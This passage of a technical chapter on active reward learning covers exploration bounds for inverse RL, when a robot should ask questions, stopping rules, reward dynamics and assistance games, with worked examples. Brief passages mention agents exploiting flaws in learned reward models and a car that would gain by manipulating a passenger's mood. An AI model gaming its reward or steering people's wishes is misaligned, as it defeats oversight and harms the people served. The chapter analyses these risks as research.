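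$$C = (H-h)\,R_{\max}\,\min\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right)$$

with high probability. Here $H$ is the length of a run, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward for one step, and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step. The term $\ell$ is a logarithm that grows slowly with $n$ and with the size of the world. The formula is cautious. With 20 states, four actions, runs of ten steps and 90% confidence, the agent needs about 180 samples of an action before the interval shrinks at all, and about 820 to halve it.

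The agent then explores in rounds:

1. It lists the policies that might still be optimal, given its current estimate of the reward.
2. It plans a route through the world that should leave the least uncertainty about those policies after the next batch of runs.
3. It follows this route for the whole batch and records the expert's recommendations and where its actions lead.
4. It updates the intervals and stops once the largest remaining error is small enough.

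A simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, treats the width of each interval as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. It therefore visits states that are currently uncertain, even if a visit will barely reduce the uncertainty or no sensible policy would go there.

Both versions assume a finite number of states and actions, runs of fixed length, and an expert whose policy is exactly optimal. Under these assumptions, the number of samples they need is at most of the order of

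$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic terms, where $\epsilon$ is the error that the designer will accept. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this by four, and doubling the length of a run multiplies it by 32. Sampling every state equally with a generative model has a bound of the same order, so in the worst case the need to travel doesn't raise the order of the bound. The full version also has a second bound, which is lower when the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best and the agent updates its plan often.

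The guarantee applies to the set of reward functions as a whole. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, so the agent still needs a separate method to pick a useful one from it.

Lindner and colleagues counted how many samples each method needed to reduce regret to 40% of the gap between the best and the worst policy. The table shows results for two of their test environments, with 50 runs in each batch.

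| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Best method with a generative model | 1,560 | 1,120 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL Greedy | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |

On Four Paths, having to travel between states raised the number of samples needed about sevenfold, even with the best exploration method. The greedy version did worse there than exploring at random. With batches of 200 runs, it needed 52,000 samples, compared with 16,160 for the full version, because the greedy version plans from its current uncertainty, and that plan goes out of date during a long batch. In a small grid world, planning the exploration made no difference.

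Each sample also includes a recommendation from the expert, so the agent received more than 10,000 recommendations in these tests, all from a computer. AceIRL reduces how much the agent has to explore, but it doesn't limit how many recommendations it requests, so it is a poor fit for a human expert with limited patience.

### Asking in the middle of a task

A robot can also wait until a real task raises a question. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let the robot decide at every step whether to interrupt its user with a choice between two actions. It works as follows:

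1. Before deployment, the robot practises many versions of the task, each with its own reward function, and learns the value of every action under each of them.
2. During the real task, it keeps a posterior over these reward functions.
3. At each step, it considers pairs of actions and estimates how much the user's answer would improve the action it takes next.
4. If the best pair scores above a threshold $c$, it asks and updates the posterior.
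5. It then takes the action with the highest average value.

The robot has done its training beforehand, so an answer changes its behaviour at once.

The score in step 3 is the expected value of information, applied to the next action. (The formula printed in the paper averages the value of the best action under each reward function. No answer can change that average in expectation, so the printed score is always zero. The text describes the intended quantity, which is the gain from choosing one action with better knowledge.)

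This rule makes the robot ask late. Suppose the garden robot has to walk from the shed to a fork before it can turn onto the path or the shortcut. At the shed, the same step is best under every possible reward function, so a question is worth nothing. At the fork, asking about the two routes is worth 1.62 points, given the robot's original probabilities.

The method also simplifies how the robot looks ahead. When the robot averages the values of an action, it assumes that it will know the true reward function from the next step on, so it values reaching the fork at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points, although without an answer it can expect only 6.4. But when it calculates the value of a question, it assumes that it will never ask another. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors tend to cancel, because the robot is too optimistic exactly where it will probably ask. In the garden, asking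 at the fork raises the expected return to about 8.0, close to the estimate of 8.8. But if the owner can't be reached at the fork, the robot can expect only 6.4, and it might have given up a safe alternative worth 8 to go there.

In a study with 22 people, Myers and colleagues compared this rule with two others in a highway simulation. The robot asked questions at random times under one rule, and when it was very unsure of the value of its best action under the other. Participants stated their preferred speed and lane, then answered questions while the car drove. They rated the statements in the last two columns from 1 to 7.

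| Rule | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | "Asked at the important points" | "Drove the way I wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Under the uncertainty rule, the robot mostly asked the same question on consecutive steps. This is probably because an answer can settle which action is better but leave the robot unsure what that action is worth, so the condition for asking remains true. Participants rated the value-of-information rule significantly higher than random timing on all five survey statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty rule only on the statement about asking at important points.

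With the rule, a simulated robot arm also scored higher while asking fewer questions when it pushed a block to a place that only a simulated user knew. The researchers then ran the rule on a real arm, again with a simulated user and only from starting positions where it had worked in simulation.

Myers and colleagues point out that people may find it hard to compare two movements of a robot arm without a good picture of each. Their method also assumes that people answer immediately, which is a more serious limitation for driving. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. In that time, a car travelling at 25 metres per second, in the middle of the range that participants could choose from, covers 75 to 125 metres. If a rule delays the question until the fork, the answer will arrive after the car has passed it. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting the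 value of questions several steps ahead, so that people have time to think, but they did not test this.

### When to stop asking

The threshold $c$ controls how readily the robot interrupts with a question. Myers and colleagues set it by trial and error to get the number of questions they wanted. Bıyık and colleagues instead derived a stopping rule for a robot that selects questions by information gain. Each question has a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

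The proof relies on the fact that answers overlap, so several answers together can't reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone. Therefore, if even the best question isn't worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost.

Like their guarantee for greedy selection, this argument covers only questions that the robot fixes in advance. Suppose the owner's favourite flower bed is equally likely to be any of six, two by the house, two by the pond and two by the gate. The robot can ask whether the bed is at a particular place, or whether it is a particular bed, and each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.94 bits. The best first question, such as "Is it by the house?", gives 0.92 bits, so under the rule the robot asks nothing. But after either answer, a second question can split the remaining beds in half, which gives another bit. The two answers together provide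 1.92 bits for a total penalty of 1.88. Following the rule loses only 0.04 bits here, so it may still be a good approximation, but it isn't optimal for a robot that adapts its questions to earlier answers.

In simulations of four tasks, with 100 simulated users each, the rule stopped asking questions close to the point where total information minus total burden on the user was highest. The researchers had tuned the burden assigned to questions on a separate group of simulated users. A designer who uses this rule has to express that burden in bits.

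A robot can also decide when to ask by watching its own progress. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) propose SPARQ, a method that requests help only if performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for some time. The robot must wait between requests and has a fixed budget for them. They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube, with a program telling the arm what to do when it asked.

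| When the arm asked | Success rate | Share of the budget used | Return after subtracting the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random times | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ halved the number of requests compared with constant asking, but so did asking at random times. The researchers attribute this to the task being so simple that help is useful at almost any moment, and note that SPARQ spread its requests more evenly over training. The experiment gives no evidence that asking when progress stalls works better than asking at random.

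The method also needs a measure of progress, which here came from the environment's own reward and the distance to the cube. An agent still learning the reward would have to measure progress with its own estimate of that reward. If the agent exploited a flaw in the estimate, its measured progress would be high and it would have no reason to ask.

### Planning a series of questions

All these rules judge one question at a time. An agent can plan ahead by treating the choice of questions as a decision process. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) proposes describing the whole field this way. The actions are the possible questions, the observations are the person's answers, and the reward is the benefit of having asked. The state consists of the data collected so far and the reward function learned from them. The paper uses this description to sort existing work and offers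 no new algorithm or experiment. It concludes that most research has concerned the kinds of question an agent can ask, and that few researchers have specified what makes a question beneficial.

For planning, the posterior over rewards is a better state than a single learned reward function, because it also records how sure the agent is. In Ijju's version, a comparison leaves the data unchanged and updates only the learned reward, so two agents with the same estimate but very different doubts could be in the same state. If the state is the posterior $b$, the best achievable return with $k$ questions left is

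$$V_k(b) = \max\Big\{\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_b[G(\pi)],\;\; \max_{q}\Big(-c(q) + \sum_a P(a \mid q, b)\,V_{k-1}(b_{q,a})\Big)\Big\}$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$ and $b_{q,a}$ is the posterior after answer $a$. The first option is to stop and act. The second is to ask the best question and continue from whatever the agent then believes. With $k = 1$, this is the greedy rule based on the expected value of information. With $k = 2$, it already solves the two-lawn case, in which a greedy robot never asks.

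Computers can rarely solve this equation exactly. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, there are 200 possible first steps and $200^5$, or about 300 billion, sequences of five. Throughout his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) chooses questions greedily because finding the best adaptive sequence is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

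The guarantees for greedy selection assume that answers have diminishing returns and that a question the agent skips now will still be available later. The second assumption usually fails when the agent is moving. Once the garden robot has passed the fork, asking about the shortcut no longer helps with this trip.

Suppose the owner will answer only one question per trip. At the fork, an answer is worth 1.62 points. Further on, a wheelbarrow blocks the way on half of all trips, and asking what to do then is worth 5 points. A greedy robot asks at the fork because the answer there has a positive value. A robot that plans ahead saves its question, because the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, which is more than 1.62.

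Greedy selection can make a robot ask too little, as with the two lawns, or too soon, as with the wheelbarrow. Raising the threshold $c$ above 1.62 would stop the robot from asking too soon, because the threshold would then represent the value of a question saved for later, but it would make asking too little a worse problem.

In a changing situation, the state of the decision process must include both the agent's position and its posterior, and each step can be a question, a movement or both. This makes planning even harder, but also more useful. AceIRL compromises by planning the movements of a whole batch of runs together while ignoring later batches.

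### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a problem of the same name, in which the agent chooses an action at each step and also whether to observe the resulting reward. The agent receives the reward either way, but each observation costs $c$. It tries to maximise its total reward minus the total cost of observing.

Suppose the garden robot can give up 5 points to learn how much the owner liked the trip it is making. Given its original probabilities, it takes the shortcut, which is worth either 10 points or −2. If it learns that the value is −2, it can switch to the path on later trips. Having this information raises the average return on each later trip from 6.4 to 8.8, a gain of 2.4 points, which justifies giving up 5 points only if at least three more trips follow. On the last trip, the information is never worth acquiring. An agent designed to learn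 the reward function for its own sake would not consider how many trips remained.

The robot can observe only the reward for what it is doing. If it had assigned *haste* a probability of 0.6, the shortcut would return 5.2 points on average, less than the 6 points for the path. The robot would have to take the shortcut to learn its reward, losing 0.8 points on average in addition to the penalty for observing the reward. Asking the owner directly would avoid the 0.8-point loss. The paper notes that the agent could ask about past or hypothetical actions if its description of a situation included everything that matters to the person.

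The layout of the environment determines which rewards an agent should observe. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) illustrates this with an agent that knows where its actions lead but not their rewards, and that incurs a penalty for each reward it observes. In *Late Fork*, the agent walks along a corridor and chooses a direction only at the end. It can't avoid the corridor, so it should observe rewards only at the fork. In *Early Fork*, it chooses at the start and each branch continues for several steps. Every reward then affects which branch is better, so it should observe them all. An agent that chose observations by information gain about the reward would value the corridor and the fork equally if it were equally unsure of both.

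Monte-Carlo tree search estimates the value of a choice by simulating many, but not all, of its possible continuations. This makes it well suited to planning actions and observations together.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* notes that the problem may become quite different from ordinary reinforcement learning when the penalty for observing a reward is very large compared with what the agent can still earn. An ordinary learner sees every reward and can correct a bad habit at any time. If an agent stops observing rewards after a misleading early observation, it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

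### When wishes change

Everything so far treats the person's reward function as fixed. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) argues that people's preferences shift in response to how others around them behave. In an example from Bıyık's thesis, another car merges aggressively in front of a passenger's car, and the passenger wants their own car to slow down. The experience annoys them, so the next time they want their car to block the one merging.

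If a passenger gives conflicting answers, a robot that assumes a single reward function has to treat one of them as a mistake. Suppose the passenger prefers to give way 97% of the time when calm and to block 97% of the time when rushed. If the robot asks equally often in each mood, the answers split evenly, and it wrongly concludes that the passenger doesn't care, even though they have a firm preference in each mood.

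Bıyık replaces the single reward function with one for each mood, plus a model of how the mood changes. After the person has experienced a stretch of driving $\xi$ in mood $m$, the probability that they move to mood $m'$ is

$$P(m' \mid m, \xi) \propto G_{mm'}\,\exp\big(U_{m'}(\xi)\big)$$

Here $G_{mm'}$ is the designer's estimate of how naturally mood $m'$ follows mood $m$, and $U_{m'}(\xi)$ measures how strongly the experience pushes the person towards mood $m'$. If the designer considers both moods equally natural, and being cut off favours the rushed mood by 2 units, the passenger has an 88% chance of becoming rushed. The robot should then expect them to choose blocking 86% of the time.

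A single comparison can't reveal these changes, so the robot asks a *hierarchical query*, which has three parts:

1. The person watches a clip that sets their mood.
2. They choose between two ways in which the scene could continue.
3. The chosen scene continues, and they choose again between two continuations.

The robot never observes the mood directly, so it updates its posterior by adding up the probability of the two answers over every possible sequence of moods. The second answer shows how the first stretch of driving affected what the person wants.

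With this model, the robot has to learn much more from the answers. For two moods, it needs four lists of weights instead of one: a reward function for each mood and a measure of what brings each mood on. The designer has to fix the number of moods beforehand. The model also assumes that the opening clip resets the person's mood and that each new mood depends only on the previous one and the latest experience, so it leaves out other influences, such as a bad morning at work. Even a correct prediction of what a rushed passenger would choose doesn't settle whether the robot should obey, since the passenger might later wish that it hadn't.

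A person's wishes can also drift slowly for no visible reason. Suppose the garden robot's uncertainty about a route's value is 2 points, and the owner rates the route with an error of 1 point, which reduces that uncertainty to 0.9 points. If the true value then drifts randomly by about half a point each week, the robot will be as unsure after 13 weeks as it was before it asked. Because old answers become less useful as wishes drift, a robot that has stopped asking eventually has to start again.

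### One policy for asking and acting

In most reward learning, the agent first learns the reward function, then treats it as settled and optimises it. An *assistance game*, also called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", combines these two phases. The person and the robot act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot looks for a single policy for the whole interaction, in which asking, watching, waiting and working are all possible actions.

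The difference appears when the timing of work and questions matters. Suppose the garden robot has to load the tools, which takes half an hour, and then carry them to the house. The owner can't be reached for the first half hour, and the robot loses 1 point for every ten minutes of delay. Loading is the same whichever route the owner prefers.

| Strategy | Expected value of the route | Cost of delay | Total |
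|---|---|---|---|
| Load and carry without asking | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Wait and ask, then load and carry | 8.0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Load, ask, then carry | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

A robot that always learns the reward function before acting does worse than one that never asks. The best strategy is to start with the work that doesn't depend on the human's answer. A robot that plans the whole interaction can find this strategy without a special rule.

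A robot in an assistance game also never stops learning. If its owner runs out shouting as it turns towards the flowers, the robot can treat the shouting as evidence about the reward function, just as it would treat an answer to a question. A robot that learns in one phase and acts in a second does not use this evidence once it is acting. The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues also suggest that continued learning helps, since the agents severely exploited the reward models only after the questions had stopped.

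The person is also a player in the game, so they can adapt their behaviour to teach the robot. An owner who normally passes a metre from the flowers might make a wide detour to show that the flowers matter. A robot that expects teaching would understand this, while one that assumes ordinary behaviour would conclude that the owner likes detours. But the robot that expects teaching would misread an owner who was just going for a walk.

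Learning the reward first lets designers test the finished reward model before any robot acts on it, and improve the learning and the acting separately. In an assistance game, the robot has to plan over its posterior and the person's behaviour at the same time, which is feasible only for small problems unless the designer simplifies heavily. The robot also depends on its response model throughout, so an error in that model affects both what it learns and how it acts.

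Changing wishes create a further difficulty for a robot that plans the whole interaction, because its actions can influence those wishes. In the driving example, the way the car drives affects the passenger's mood. Suppose the best trip scores 5 points under the calm reward function and 8 under the rushed one. A car that maximises the score for whatever mood the passenger is in would gain by making them feel rushed. The two reward functions have no common scale, so the 3 extra points don't mean that the passenger is better off. The designer has to decide which mood's wishes count, and the passenger's comparisons between trips can't settle that.
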